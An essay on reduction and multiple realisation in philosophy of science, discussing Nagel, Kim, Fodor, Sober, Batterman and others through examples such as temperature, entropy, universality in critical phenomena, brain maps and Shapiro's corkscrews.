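Other findings apply much more widely. The psychologist Roger Shepard studied how people and animals generalise from one experience to another, as when someone who enjoys an unfamiliar fruit tries a similar one. He found that the probability of generalising falls off exponentially as things become less alike. If it drops to a half at a certain distance, it drops to a quarter at twice that distance and an eighth at three times. The pattern held in experiments on how pigeons see colours and how people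 hear Morse code. Shepard also showed that, on some simple assumptions, a well-designed creature would generalise in this way. We can therefore reasonably expect the same curve in the next species we test.

Block is careful about arguments from evolution. Distracting pain seems useful when it makes an animal attend to its injury, but someone running from a bear on a sprained ankle would do better to ignore it. We often can't tell whether evolution selected a trait or produced it as a by-product. The Disney Principle applies either way, because it concerns what is physically possible to build.

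Block concludes that kinds are relative and come in degrees. A mental kind may support good predictions about some properties and poor ones about others. He agrees with Kim that there is probably no science of all possible perception, but he thinks perception in evolved creatures can be multiply realised and still have laws. Block's view of kinds undermines the fourth premise of Fodor's argument, that a disjunction of realisers does not name a kind, because whether something is a kind no longer has a simple answer. It also undermines Kim's claim that if either pain or the list of its realisers is a kind, the other must be too.

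### A gas and a radiation bath

Needham's further objection to local reduction comes from physics. Te Vrugt and colleagues, including Needham, consider a box of gas in equilibrium with a bath of radiation. They argue that if we only reduced the temperature of the gas to one quantity and the temperature of the radiation to another, we would overlook why the two are in equilibrium, which is that they have the same temperature.

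The local links correctly give the temperature as 2E/3Nk for a helium-like gas and (E/aV)^(1/4) for radiation. We can derive laws about gases from the first link and laws about radiation from the second. But thermodynamics also has laws about different kinds of system in contact with each other. Heat flows from the hotter system to the colder one, and two systems that are each in equilibrium with a third are in equilibrium with each other. A law restricted to gases doesn't cover what happens between a gas and radiation.

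Kim could treat "gas in contact with radiation" as another type of system and reduce the law of heat flow for that type too. Gases, radiation and spins would give six such pairings, counting pairs of the same kind, and ten kinds of system would give fifty-five. Even with a derivation for each pairing, we would still not know why they all led to the same law.

The same calculation applies to every kind of system. Suppose that radiation at 600 K passes a millionth of a joule to helium at 300 K. The radiation loses about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ joules per kelvin of entropy and the helium gains about 3.3 × 10⁻⁹, so the total entropy rises. Heat keeps flowing until moving a little more energy would no longer raise the total. At that point the entropy of each system changes with energy at the same rate, so by the general definition of temperature they are equally hot. The number of molecules in the gas and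 the number of photons in the radiation don't have to match.

A defender of local reduction might say that a common functional definition supplies what the separate links leave out. Block asked what all pains have in common that makes them pains, and Kim answered that they share a pattern of causes and effects. Similarly, we could define temperature as the quantity that is equal in two systems when no net heat flows between them. The gas and the radiation each have a quantity that plays this role, though the two quantities are physically different.

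That is a good answer to what they have in common, but the definition doesn't explain why 2E/3Nk for the gas and (E/aV)^(1/4) for the radiation are the quantities that balance. We need the argument about entropy to explain that, and it is the same for every kind of system. Once we have it, the local links are special cases of a general one, and we no longer need to reduce temperature separately for each system.

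Kim wrote in 1999 that a multiply realised property is too varied in its causes and effects to appear in laws. Te Vrugt and colleagues reply that an account of reduction that implies this about temperature can't be a reasonable account of physics. But Kim also wrote that we have no clear reason to count two realisers as different unless they differ significantly in their causal powers. He could therefore reply that the gas and the radiation don't count as different realisers, since both give heat to anything colder.

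But they differ significantly in other ways, such as how quickly their energy rises with temperature. Block's idea that kinds are relative fits this case better than Kim's choice between one kind and two. Experiments on helium let us predict which way heat will flow between any two bodies, but not how much energy it will take to heat some radiation.

### Defining a role and finding what fills it

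In later work, Kim proposed *functional reduction*, which develops an idea of Lewis's. Esfeld, Sachse and Soom, in *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction*, describe it in three steps:

1. Define the higher-level property by its causal role, especially its characteristic effects.
2. Find the lower-level states that fill this role.
3. Explain how each of these states produces the effects.

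Classical geneticists, for example, identify a gene by what it does: parents pass it to their offspring, and it affects traits such as the colour of a blossom. The stretches of DNA that fill this role often differ in their molecular details, but molecular biologists can explain, for each stretch, how cells copy it and use it to make proteins that lead to the trait.

If a piece of DNA plays the part that defines a gene for purple blossoms, it is such a gene, so there is no further correlation to explain, as with the ticket machines. Kim considered this a different model of reduction from Nagel's, and a better one.

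Ausonio Marras argued in 2002 that Kim had attacked an impoverished version of Nagel's model, and that the main idea of functional reduction fits the model when the model is read properly. The example of the gene supports him. Nagel required a link between the vocabularies of the two theories but never said the link must be impossible to explain. A functional definition together with some molecular biology lets us *deduce* that whatever has this piece of DNA has the gene. We can then use the result as a bridge law to derive other laws.

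Functional reduction doesn't avoid bridge laws altogether. Esfeld and colleagues point out that the second step needs a link between the two vocabularies. Geneticists describe the gene's effect as a purple blossom, while molecular biologists describe a pigment with a certain structure. To recognise the DNA as the gene for purple, someone has to know that petals containing the pigment look purple. The functional definition replaces a question about genes with one about colours, which may be easier but is of the same type.

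The deduced links also give only sufficient conditions, since a different piece of DNA could do the same job. Esfeld and colleagues conclude that such links are enough to explain each particular gene but not to derive the laws of genetics. Kim's method therefore doesn't solve the problem that local reduction was supposed to solve.

### Finer functional kinds

Esfeld and colleagues also think local reduction fails to preserve the theory being reduced. "Pain in octopuses" is a hybrid term that combines a word from psychology with a classification of animals that psychology alone doesn't supply. If we replace "pain" with a set of such terms, we lose the general pattern that made the psychological term useful. They cite Kim's own admission that a property of this kind "has been reduced – eliminatively".

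They propose dividing the higher-level kind into *functional sub-types*, each of which applies to exactly the same things as one physical realiser. The sub-types must differ in what their members do, and the higher-level science must be able to describe the difference in its own terms. This is plausible because, as they observe, we would have no reason to assign states with exactly the same causal powers to different physical types.

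The ticket machines show how this could work. Suppose the cog machine stops working in a sandstorm and the circuit machine stops working in a heatwave. Both are "waiting for a second coin", but sand can interrupt one kind of waiting and heat can interrupt the other. An engineer can describe these two sub-types without mentioning cogs or circuits. If each sub-type matches one mechanism exactly, we can derive from the workings of the cogs that sand-sensitive machines release tickets, and from the workings of the circuits that heat-sensitive machines do. We can still keep the original kind, defined by what the sub-types have in common.

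Genes may offer real examples. Two different DNA sequences can code for the same protein, and cells sometimes make the protein faster from one than from the other. If the speed affected how well a plant grew in the cold, geneticists could distinguish the two sequences by their effects alone.

The proposal preserves the higher-level theory better than a list of species does. It would fail, though, if two physically different realisers had the same effects when described in the higher-level science's terms. For example, two coins of different metals may conduct heat differently, but economists have no use for a term that classifies money by its conductivity. Even where the sub-types exist, a complete list of realisers is still needed.

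### What role does entropy play?

Robertson uses a similar approach to reduce the second law of thermodynamics. She doesn't think every reduction must be functional, and she doubts that the causal roles so important to Kim belong in physics. For her, a role is a pattern of behaviour. For example, "being locked" is a functional property that a padlock and a combination lock can both provide, although only one needs a key.

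She thinks a role is a better test than Schaffner's strong analogy because it specifies which differences we should tolerate. On her view, a difference is harmless if the statistical quantity can still play the role of the thermodynamic one.

To find the role of entropy, she separates two laws that people often conflate when discussing irreversibility. According to *Time, and Time Again*, her summary for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, the "minus first law" is that an isolated system will settle into equilibrium by itself. The second law concerns changes from one equilibrium state to another, and forbids any that lower a system's entropy without a compensating change in its surroundings. A system in equilibrium stays as it is, so changing it to another equilibrium state takes an intervention, such as moving a piston or altering a magnetic field.

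Robertson then specifies entropy's role for a thermally isolated system, one that exchanges no heat with its surroundings. The system's entropy must stay constant in a *quasi-static* process, which is slow enough to keep the system close to equilibrium throughout. In any other process, its entropy must increase. She argues that Gibbs's entropy plays this role in quantum statistical mechanics.

We can see both halves of the role in a set of electron spins. Suppose nine-tenths of the spins point with a field of one tesla and a tenth point against it, so their temperature is about 0.6 K and their Gibbs entropy is 0.33k per spin. If we slowly double the field, the energies of the two directions move apart but the proportions stay the same. The entropy is still 0.33k per spin, because Gibbs's formula depends only on the probabilities, but the temperature doubles to about 1.2 K.

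Now suppose we keep the strength of the field the same but turn its direction by 60 degrees, too quickly for the spins to follow. According to quantum theory, the probability of finding a spin pointing in the direction of the new field is only 0.7. Once the spins have settled, their entropy is about 0.61k per spin and their temperature is about 1.6 K. Turning the field back won't restore the original state.

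The phrase "once the spins have settled down" raises a difficulty. If we follow the exact quantum state of the isolated spins, its Gibbs entropy stays at 0.33k. We get 0.61k by describing the spins with the equilibrium probabilities for their new energy. Robertson can say that the settling belongs to the minus first law, and in a separate paper she defends using coarse-graining to explain it. It is reasonable to treat the two questions separately, but the reduction of the second law then depends on whether that other explanation succeeds.

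Callender's objection to defining entropy for ensembles applies to Gibbs's entropy too. Robertson discusses a similar worry about temperature, raised by the philosopher Lawrence Sklar, who asked how a non-statistical quantity could be identical to a statistical one such as mean kinetic energy. Robertson replies that the difference may not matter if temperature's only role is to be equal in systems that are in equilibrium with each other. The same reply can be made about entropy, and it has some force, because the laws that physicists can derive from statistical mechanics are themselves about what will probably happen.

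But this reply works only if entropy's role doesn't require it to be a property of an individual system. Callender thinks the role does require this, since he wants a quantity that falls if the gas in a particular box goes back into one half of it. Robertson accepts that functionalism can't settle such disputes and that we have to examine the physical theory in detail. Thermodynamics doesn't easily settle this one either, because in its strict form it rules out the gas going back.

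## Does a derivation from microscopic detail explain a general law?

Suppose physicists list every realiser of some higher-level property and derive a law about it from their own theory. Someone could accept every step of the derivation and still think it explains the law badly. Nagel defined reduction as a kind of explanation, so he couldn't ignore this objection, even if the derivation met his formal conditions.

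Hilary Putnam raised this question in "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975). He imagined a rigid cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, and a board with two holes, a square with one-inch sides and a circle one inch across. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one.

The peg fits through the square hole with a sixteenth of an inch to spare. The diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches, which is too long for a circle one inch across. Tilting the peg doesn't help, because its centre must pass through the hole, and every flat slice through the centre of a cube is at least as large as a face. A face of this cube has an area of about 0.88 square inches, while the round hole has an area of only 0.79.

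This explanation doesn't mention atoms. A physicist could instead start from the positions of the roughly 10²⁴ atoms in the peg and calculate where they can go. Putnam thought that this calculation would be either no explanation or a "terrible" one, because it hides the relevant facts among many irrelevant ones. It would also apply only to this peg, since there will never be another with the same arrangement of atoms. The geometrical explanation applies to any rigid peg of the same size and shape, and Putnam thought this generality made it objectively better.

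### Too much detail

Sober replies that explaining too much is different from not explaining at all. The atoms help explain why the peg sticks, because their arrangement and the forces between them make it a rigid cube. The peg's green colour does not explain why it sticks, since colour has no effect.

Comparing the peg's atoms with its colour can't support Putnam's claim that the dimensions matter and the atoms don't. The peg would still stick if we painted it red or changed its atoms, as long as we kept its dimensions. But to support the claim, we would also have to imagine changing the dimensions while leaving every atom as it is, which the laws of nature make impossible.

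Sober thinks that science values both depth and breadth, and that no objective rule ranks one above the other. The geometrical explanation treats two pegs made of different materials alike, while the atomic one treats them separately. Scientists have good reason to prefer unified theories when deciding what to believe, because such theories tend to predict better. But in Putnam's example we already accept both accounts of the peg, and Sober thinks that choosing between them as explanations is a matter of taste.

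Haug, in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details*, denies that the choice between a more detailed and a less detailed explanation is just a matter of taste. If someone breaks a wine glass by shouting "shatter", an explanation that cites the pitch and loudness of the shout is better than one that also cites the word's meaning. Haug thinks irrelevant detail can be a fault even when it doesn't make an explanation less general. For example, we can describe a sphere that moves without spinning by an equation for its motion along a line, or we can add an equation for its spin and set the spin to zero. Both descriptions apply to exactly the same spheres, but the second contains a quantity we don't need. Similarly, a list of every possible material for the peg would be as general as the geometrical explanation, but it would include unnecessary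 details about chemical bonds and the angles between them.

The comparison with the wine glass is imperfect, because the chemical bonds keep the peg rigid, whereas the meaning of the word had no effect on the glass. Haug's argument also makes multiple realisation unnecessary to the objection, since the atomic details would be just as distracting if only one material could form a rigid peg. Nagel required the reducing theory to explain the reduced laws, but not to explain them better than any other theory could, so someone can prefer the geometrical explanation and still accept the reduction.

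### Averages over realisers

Many laws in the special sciences give only probabilities, and microscopic details can then make a difference to what we should expect. Sober's example is smoking and lung cancer. Suppose that every cigarette contains one of two harmful ingredients, A₁ or A₂, and that half of all smokers inhale each. If A₁ gives a smoker a 20 per cent chance of lung cancer and A₂ a 10 per cent chance, the chance for smokers in general is

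(0.5 × 20%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 15%

These numbers are only an illustration, but the same calculation applies to other multiply realised properties. The higher-level probability is an average of the probabilities for the realisers, weighted by how common each realiser is. Doctors who know which ingredient a patient inhaled can replace the average with the more accurate probability for that ingredient. They may also learn which kind of tumour to expect, and so which treatment to try.

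The average can change even if the effects of the ingredients don't. If manufacturers change their tobacco so that only a fifth of smokers inhale A₁, the figure for smokers in general falls to 12 per cent. Sober therefore doubts that such a generalisation is a law, if laws have to stay the same over time. To derive the figure, we need to know how common each ingredient is, which is a fact about the tobacco trade, not a law of chemistry.

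Sober finds a kind of reductionism in this example. Once we know that someone inhales A₁ from cigarettes, learning that they smoke doesn't change the probability of 20 per cent. But if we know only that they smoke, learning which ingredient they inhale changes the probability from 15 per cent to either 20 or 10. Defenders of the multiple realisation argument usually accept that the physical facts at any moment determine all the other facts at that moment. It follows that a complete physical description fixes the probabilities of whatever happens next, and that adding facts from psychology or economics can't improve the prediction. Higher-level descriptions are rarely complete in this way.

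Higher-level explanations can be complete for some purposes. Katie Robertson's *Autonomy generalised* counts a higher-level science as autonomous to the extent that its facts *screen off* the details beneath them, which means that the details become irrelevant once we know the higher-level facts. In Putnam's example, if we know that a peg is a rigid cube of a certain size, information about its atoms doesn't help us predict whether it will fit through a given hole. In Sober's example, knowing that somebody smokes doesn't screen off which carcinogen is in the smoke, and that detail may still help us predict whether they will get cancer. The two examples differ in this respect, and neither shows what is true of special sciences in general.

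Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, objects that Sober explains one person's cancer, while the multiple realisation argument concerns a whole class of cases. For Ross, a cause is something we could change in order to change the effect. In the example, 150 of every thousand smokers get lung cancer, 100 because of A₁, a carcinogen in cigarettes, and 50 because of another, A₂. Removing A₁ would prevent 100 cases, but persuading everyone to stop smoking would prevent all 150.

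Ross argues that such details explain too little, and compares the case to that of a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the pigeon pecked at a target because it was scarlet wrongly suggests that the pigeon would ignore a crimson one. Similarly, naming A₁ as *the* cause of lung cancer wrongly suggests that cigarettes without A₁ are safe.

This is a good criticism of citing a single ingredient, but a reductionist can cite both. Sober did so when he derived a law from the full list of its realisers, and his argument concerns a whole class of cases. Ross replies that it isn't clear what it would mean to change a disjunction. But a filter that removed both ingredients would make "inhales A₁ or A₂" false of every smoker. Making it true is ambiguous, since we would have to choose an ingredient, but making someone smoke is also ambiguous, since we would have to choose a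 cigarette.

Ross also appeals to scientific practice. Somewhere between 75 and 300 mutations can cause retinitis pigmentosa, a disease that destroys sight. To explain the disease, researchers look for an effect that all the mutations share, in this case the death of light-sensitive cells in the retina, rather than listing the mutations. This common cause of the symptoms is at a level between the genes and the symptoms. Ross concludes that the best explanation of a general fact may be at any level, and that which level is best is not a matter of taste.

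The search for a common cause is a more serious problem for the reductionist. When several different things have the same effect, scientists want to know why, and listing those things does not explain it.

### Why do unlike things behave alike?

Robert Batterman has asked a similar question about physics since "Multiple Realizability and Universality" (2000). In *Autonomy of Theories*, Batterman (2017) asks how systems that are radically different at small scales can behave almost identically at large ones. Engineers, for example, can predict how water and oil flow with a theory that treats both as continuous substances and ignores their molecules. Deriving each liquid's flow from its molecules would explain why that liquid flows as it does, but Batterman thinks it would not explain why the differences between the molecules matter so little.

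Sober's list of realisers doesn't help explain why they behave alike. Franklin and Robertson (2022), in their review of Batterman's *A Middle Way* (2021), object that the list leaves the shared behaviour looking like a pure coincidence.

Suppose physicists prove separately that a wooden peg, a steel peg and a plastic peg won't fit through the round hole. We can easily explain why the shared result is no coincidence. Each proof establishes that the peg is a rigid cube of a certain size, and the rest follows from geometry. Similarly, the general relation between entropy and energy explains what bodies at the same temperature have in common. Batterman's main examples are harder to explain this way, because it isn't obvious what the systems share.

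At atmospheric pressure, water boils at 100 °C, and the steam takes up about 1,600 times as much room as the liquid. At higher pressures, the boiling point rises and the densities of the liquid and the vapour get closer. They become equal at the *critical point*, at about 374 °C and 218 times atmospheric pressure. A magnet also has a critical temperature, above which it loses its magnetism.

Near its critical point, a fluid becomes extremely easy to compress. If t is its distance from the critical temperature, its compressibility is proportional to

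t^(−γ)

where γ is a number called a *critical exponent*. For ordinary fluids γ is about 1.24, so a fluid ten times closer to its critical temperature is about 17 times as compressible. Franklin (2019), in *Universality Reduced*, points out that the susceptibility of a magnet, which measures how strongly it responds to a magnetic field, can follow the same law with the same γ. This is true of magnets whose atoms can point in only two opposite directions.

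Physicists call such agreement *universality*, and systems with the same critical exponents form a *universality class*. Lavis and colleagues explain that a system's class depends mainly on its number of dimensions and on a symmetry, such as whether "up" and "down" are interchangeable. In a two-dimensional version of such a magnet, γ is 1.75. Systems in the same class can still have different critical temperatures. Carbon dioxide has the same exponent as water, but its critical temperature is only 31 °C, and we need to know about its molecules to explain that.

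### How coarse-graining removes the differences

Physicists explain universality with a method called *renormalisation*. Picture a magnet as a three-dimensional grid of tiny arrows, each of which points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. The method has four steps:

1. Group the arrows into cubes that are two arrows wide.
2. Replace each cube with one arrow that points the way most of its arrows do, with some rule for ties.
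3. Work out what forces between the new arrows would produce the same large-scale behaviour.
4. Shrink the picture until the new arrows are as close together as the old ones were, then start again.

Suppose that in one magnet only nearest neighbours affect each other, and in another the forces reach a little further. If both are at their critical temperatures, their forces become more alike each time we repeat the steps. The difference that shrinks most slowly falls to about 0.56 of its previous size each time, so about 0.3 per cent of it is left after ten rounds. Both magnets approach the same set of forces, called a *fixed point*, which further grouping does not change. Physicists call the details that die away *irrelevant*.

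A magnet that is slightly off its critical temperature eventually moves away from the fixed point. Each round multiplies t by about 3.0 and divides the susceptibility, measured in the new units, by about 3.9. A magnet at distance t is therefore 3.9 times as susceptible as the same magnet at distance 3t. This gives the exponent:

γ = ln 3.9 / ln 3.0 ≈ 1.24

The numbers 3.0 and 3.9 depend on the fixed point, not on the magnet we started with, so every system that approaches this fixed point has the same γ. These systems include fluids. We can model a fluid by dividing it into small cells and letting each arrow show whether its cell is more or less dense than average.

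Franklin thinks that only a more abstract version of the method, with continuous fields in place of arrows, explains universality adequately. This version also sorts details into those that grow and those that die away. In general, he explains a multiply realised phenomenon by finding what the realisers have in common and then showing that this is enough to produce the phenomenon, however else they differ.

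Renormalisation also explains why very simple models can be accurate. A grid of arrows describes water poorly, yet it gives the right exponent γ. According to *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2023), such "minimal models" give accurate numbers because they are in the same universality class as the real system. Adding the true shape of a water molecule would make the model more realistic without changing γ.

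### Is this answer a reduction?

Batterman says that renormalisation and similar methods are "not bottom-up derivational explanations", in a passage that Franklin quotes. He says this partly because the fixed point requires an infinite *correlation length*, the distance over which the arrows noticeably affect one another. No real magnet is infinitely large, so this resembles the objection about infinitely many molecules in the theory of condensation. Juha Saatsi and Alexander Reutlinger describe and reject the version of this objection that concerns universality. Margaret Morrison objects for a related reason, because she thinks renormalisation is a source of physical information as well as a way of calculating.

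Franklin replies that the infinite correlation length is only a convenient approximation to a large finite one. When a fluid's temperature is within a millionth of its critical value, its correlation length is roughly a thousandth of a millimetre. A container one centimetre wide is ten thousand times wider, so its walls make almost no difference. Experimenters measure the exponents near the critical point, where the finite fluid behaves practically like an infinite one.

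He also tries to explain from the molecules upwards why renormalisation works. The method relies on the system looking much the same at every scale. The exponents reflect this, because increasing t fourfold reduces the compressibility by a factor of about 5.6 whether t starts large or small. In a fluid, it normally takes heat to pull molecules apart and form vapour. At the critical point this extra heat is no longer needed, so nothing keeps the bubbles small. They appear in every size, and in some fluids they scatter so much light that the clear liquid turns milky. In a magnet, patches of reversed arrows grow in much the same way. Since the bubbles and patches contain enormous numbers of particles, the details of the forces between neighbours hardly matter.

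Franklin admits that this account of fluids is qualitative, because exact models are hardest to build when fluctuations of every size matter. He also assumes, without arguing the point in this paper, that we can give a microscopic explanation of each system's dimension and symmetry. He has therefore shown how a reduction could go, but has left some of the steps to fill in.

Someone could also ask Batterman's question again. Why do a fluid and a magnet both look the same at every scale, when the forces that produce bubbles in one are different from those that produce patches in the other? Franklin and Robertson answer that every explanation has to start somewhere, and that this kind of similarity is too common to seem like much of a coincidence. Their answer is a little hasty. In both systems, two phases become indistinguishable at the critical point, so a region of one inside the other takes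 almost no free energy to create, however large it is.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "bottom-up" means. Batterman is right that we could derive the behaviour of each fluid separately without learning why they behave alike. To learn that, we have to consider a whole family of possible systems and find out which of their differences do not affect this shared behaviour. But statistical mechanics can describe such a family, and physicists can deduce from the forces between the parts which differences matter. Nagel never required the premises of a reduction to be about one system at a time.

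### Emergence with reduction

In *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, Butterfield (2011) calls behaviour "emergent" if it is novel compared with the behaviour of the parts and robust, meaning that it stays the same when various details change. He takes reduction to be deduction with the help of suitable definitions, much as Nagel did. He argues that the same behaviour can be both emergent and reducible, whereas many philosophers use "emergent" for behaviour that they think nobody could deduce from a theory of the parts.

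Butterfield argues that we can deduce something novel by taking a limit, even though the conclusion of a valid argument adds nothing to its premises. For example, suppose that N arrows are locked together so that they always point the same way, in a field so weak that a single arrow would have an average alignment of 1 per cent. The average alignment of the group is tanh(0.01N), which rises from zero and levels off at 1 as N grows. It is 76 per cent for a hundred arrows and almost 100 per cent for a thousand. If we reverse the field, the group turns round. This change becomes more abrupt as the number of arrows increases, and with infinitely many it is a jump at exactly zero field.

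No finite group of arrows jumps in this strict sense, but a large one comes so close that we couldn't tell the difference. In the companion paper, *Less is Different* (2011), Butterfield holds that only this weaker kind of emergence, with a finite number of parts, is physically real. He can therefore agree with Batterman that limits help us understand large systems and still deny that limits are an obstacle to reduction.

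Butterfield is less sympathetic to Batterman's appeal to multiple realisation. He reads it as largely a version of Fodor's argument, which he thinks Sober has definitively refuted. He also takes Nagel to have required that the lower-level side of a bridge law play some part in the reducing theory, which would rule out a very mixed list of realisers. He rejects this requirement because he agrees with Sober that even a highly disjunctive derivation can explain a law.

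Butterfield's companion paper gives Batterman more support than this suggests. In it, he complains that saying only that higher-level properties depend on lower-level ones is rarely enlightening, since the lower-level alternatives might be completely unlike one another. Sober's list has a similar weakness unless we add something like the argument about fixed points.

In his 2021 book, Batterman discusses materials with structure on a scale between atoms and everyday objects. One example is a block made of alternating layers of metal and plastic in equal amounts. If the metal conducts electricity ten thousand times as well as the plastic, the block conducts about 2,500 times as well along the layers as across them. To predict this, we need to know how the pieces connect as well as how much there is of each material. Batterman thinks that physicists need such intermediate structures both to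 connect large scales with small ones and to give good explanations. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* describes a wider movement among philosophers to study how scientists model several scales at once, instead of studying logical relations between theories.

Franklin and Robertson agree that the best explanation is often at an intermediate scale, and that telling physicists always to start with atoms would be foolish. They don't think this rules out reduction, and the example of the layered block supports their view. We need to know where the layers are, but the positions of the atoms already determine that.

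They suggest that similar strategies may explain other cases of multiple realisation. For pain, neuroscientists would have to find a feature that the nervous systems of mammals and octopuses share, and show that it leads to the same behaviour despite their other differences.

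## Is multiple realisation as common as the objection assumes?

Putnam thought it very unlikely that all creatures in pain share a physical state, and Fodor expected psychology to be like economics in this respect. Neither examined much neuroscience. Most early critics accepted that mental states are multiply realised and disputed only what follows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nick Zangwill was the first to object, in 1992, that nobody had proved multiple realisation. Animals of different species have different senses and limbs, so a state such as hunger has different causes and effects in each species, unless we describe it very roughly.

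### Maps of the brain

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1999) argue that neuroscientists routinely rely on similarities between species. At the start of the twentieth century, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, into 47 areas by cell type and layer thickness. He studied 55 mammal species and gave an area the same number in each species where he thought he had found it. By 1991, Daniel Felleman and David van Essen had distinguished 32 visual areas in the macaque monkey, mostly by tracing the connections between cells. They did this mainly to understand human vision.

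Research on monkeys has also changed how psychologists describe seeing. Monkeys with damage to one pathway in the brain have trouble recognising objects, while monkeys with damage to another can't use a landmark to choose a location. Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin concluded that the brain processes *what* a thing is separately from *where* it is. Later research found many connections between the two pathways, but Bechtel and Mundale doubt that anyone would have thought of the distinction by studying behaviour alone. If monkeys and people used completely different neural mechanisms to see, we could learn little about human vision by studying monkeys.

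They make a similar point about brain scans. Researchers average the scans of several people, and if each person used a different part of the brain for the same task, the average would show no clear pattern. The clear patterns in these averages are good evidence that people use the same parts of the brain, but weaker evidence that they use the same mechanism. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, which could be connected differently in different people.

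Bechtel and Mundale argue that multiple realisation seemed obvious because philosophers described mental states coarsely and brain states finely. If "hunger" means any state that makes an animal look for food, then people and octopuses both get hungry. But they look for different foods in different ways, so on a finer description their hunger differs, as their brains do. Bechtel and Mundale think that if we describe minds and brains in the same detail, we will usually find that mental states and brain states match one to one.

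Philosophers who compared a rough psychological description with a detailed neural one didn't show that no neural description matches the psychological one. But using equal detail doesn't guarantee a match. Neuroscientists might find no rough neural description that covers hungry people and hungry octopuses and nothing else. They could define a brain state as "whatever makes the animal look for food", but that just repeats the psychological description.

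The maps have a related problem. Bechtel and Mundale stress that neuroscientists use psychological functions to decide where one brain area ends and another begins. Nagel held that scientists can test a bridge law only if they can identify each of the two states it links without relying on the other. If an area counts as visual partly because the animal sees with it, the link between the area and vision is partly true by definition. The cells Brodmann used and the connections van Essen used help here because anatomists can identify them without knowing what the animal sees.

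In *Testing Multiple Realizability*, Sungsu Kim (not Jaegwon Kim, who defended local reduction) objects that Bechtel and Mundale chose the wrong evidence. The brain areas they compare are homologous, or inherited from a common ancestor, so we should expect them to be alike. A fairer test would use similar traits that evolved separately.

Electric fish provide an example of multiple realisation. Some fish in South America and Africa sense their surroundings with a weak electric field that oscillates hundreds of times a second. If two of them meet at nearly the same frequency, their signals interfere, so the fish with the higher frequency raises it and the other lowers its own. The South American and African fish evolved this behaviour independently. Both work out which way to shift by comparing the timing of signals from different parts of the body, but the African fish do this in the hindbrain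 and the South American fish in the midbrain. Ken Aizawa and Carl Gillett, in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, report that Brian Keeley, who studied this case in 2000, accepted it as multiple realisation. Keeley also found that research on the fish's behaviour and research on their brains had guided each other. Aizawa and Gillett conclude that multiple realisation is compatible with neuroscience being useful to psychology. The success of research on monkeys is therefore weaker evidence against multiple realisation than it first seems.

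### Shapiro's corkscrews

In "Multiple Realizations" (2000), Lawrence Shapiro asked what makes two realisers different. Nobody would call a red corkscrew and a blue one two realisations of a corkscrew, because colour doesn't help to remove corks. Shapiro says the same of a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design, because the metals matter only for their rigidity and both are rigid enough. But a waiter's corkscrew, which has one lever that rests on the rim of the bottle, differs in a relevant way from a winged one, which has two arms that the user pushes down.

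Shapiro turned this into a dilemma. If two supposed realisers share everything that matters to the function, they are really one realiser, so there is no multiple realisation. If they differ in how they perform the function, they are different kinds of thing, and we shouldn't expect many laws about both. "Corkscrews remove corks" covers both designs, but it is true by definition. *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* quotes Shapiro's conclusion that the special sciences either have no independence from lower-level sciences or "have no empirical laws".

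The second half of the dilemma is too strong. A gas and radiation have their temperatures in very different ways, yet it is an empirical law that heat flows from the hotter to the colder. In *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, Alexander Rosenberg replies that Shapiro overlooked the main source of multiple realisation in nature, which is natural selection. Selection favours structures for their effects, so very different structures can survive because they do the same job. This explains why living things might have relevantly different realisers, but we still have to find out whether any informative laws apply to them.

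The first half is more convincing, but it may only raise the same question at a lower level. Steel and aluminium corkscrews are both rigid, but a physicist can still ask whether their atoms make them rigid in the same way.

### Four conditions

Thomas Polger and Shapiro developed a fuller account in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). They restate its conditions in the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017). Two types of thing, A and B, are different realisers of a kind if:

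1. One way of classifying things puts A and B in the same kind.
2. Another way of classifying things puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that put them together in the first.
4. The difference between them is more than the ordinary variation among members of the shared kind.

A digital watch and an analogue watch meet all four conditions. Both are watches, a repairer would treat them differently, and their different mechanisms enable each to keep time. Two analogue watches with minute hands of slightly different lengths fail the fourth condition, since watches of the same type ordinarily vary in this way.

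We can apply the conditions to an experiment described in Polger's *Multiple Realizability* (2024), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of ferrets to the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The ferrets could then respond to light with their auditory cortex, which looks like a new way to realise sight. But they saw much less well than ordinary ferrets, so it isn't clear that they had the same capacity, as the first condition requires. The rewired cortex had also developed some of visual cortex's distinctive structure. If this structure is what enabled the ferrets to see, the third condition fails, because the two cortices are similar in that respect.

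Temperature does better on this test and counts as multiply realised. Helium and radiation at 300 K belong together in thermodynamics, but they are different kinds of thing in a theory of what things are made of. Helium has its temperature because of how energy is spread among a fixed number of atoms, and radiation because of how energy is spread among photons that the walls constantly emit and absorb. The features that give each its temperature also make them different kinds, so the third condition holds. The fourth holds as well, because the difference between helium and radiation is much greater than the variation between two samples of helium.

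If our second classification instead groups bodies by how quickly their entropy rises with their energy, helium and radiation at 300 K belong together, so the second condition fails. Whether a property is multiply realised therefore depends on which lower-level kinds we compare it with. For Nagel's purposes, these should be kinds in the reducing theory, which may include more abstract kinds than "gas" and "radiation".

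### Two versions of a red pigment

Aizawa and Gillett think that multiple realisation is extremely common. They hold that lower-level properties realise a higher-level property when they together give a thing the powers that define the higher-level property. If different sets of properties at the same level do this in two things, the higher-level property is multiply realised. They therefore count the properties of steel atoms and those of aluminium atoms as two realisations of being a corkscrew, which Shapiro denies. Not every difference creates a new realisation. Gillett gives the example of a trace element that turns an aluminium corkscrew yellow without affecting its rigidity.

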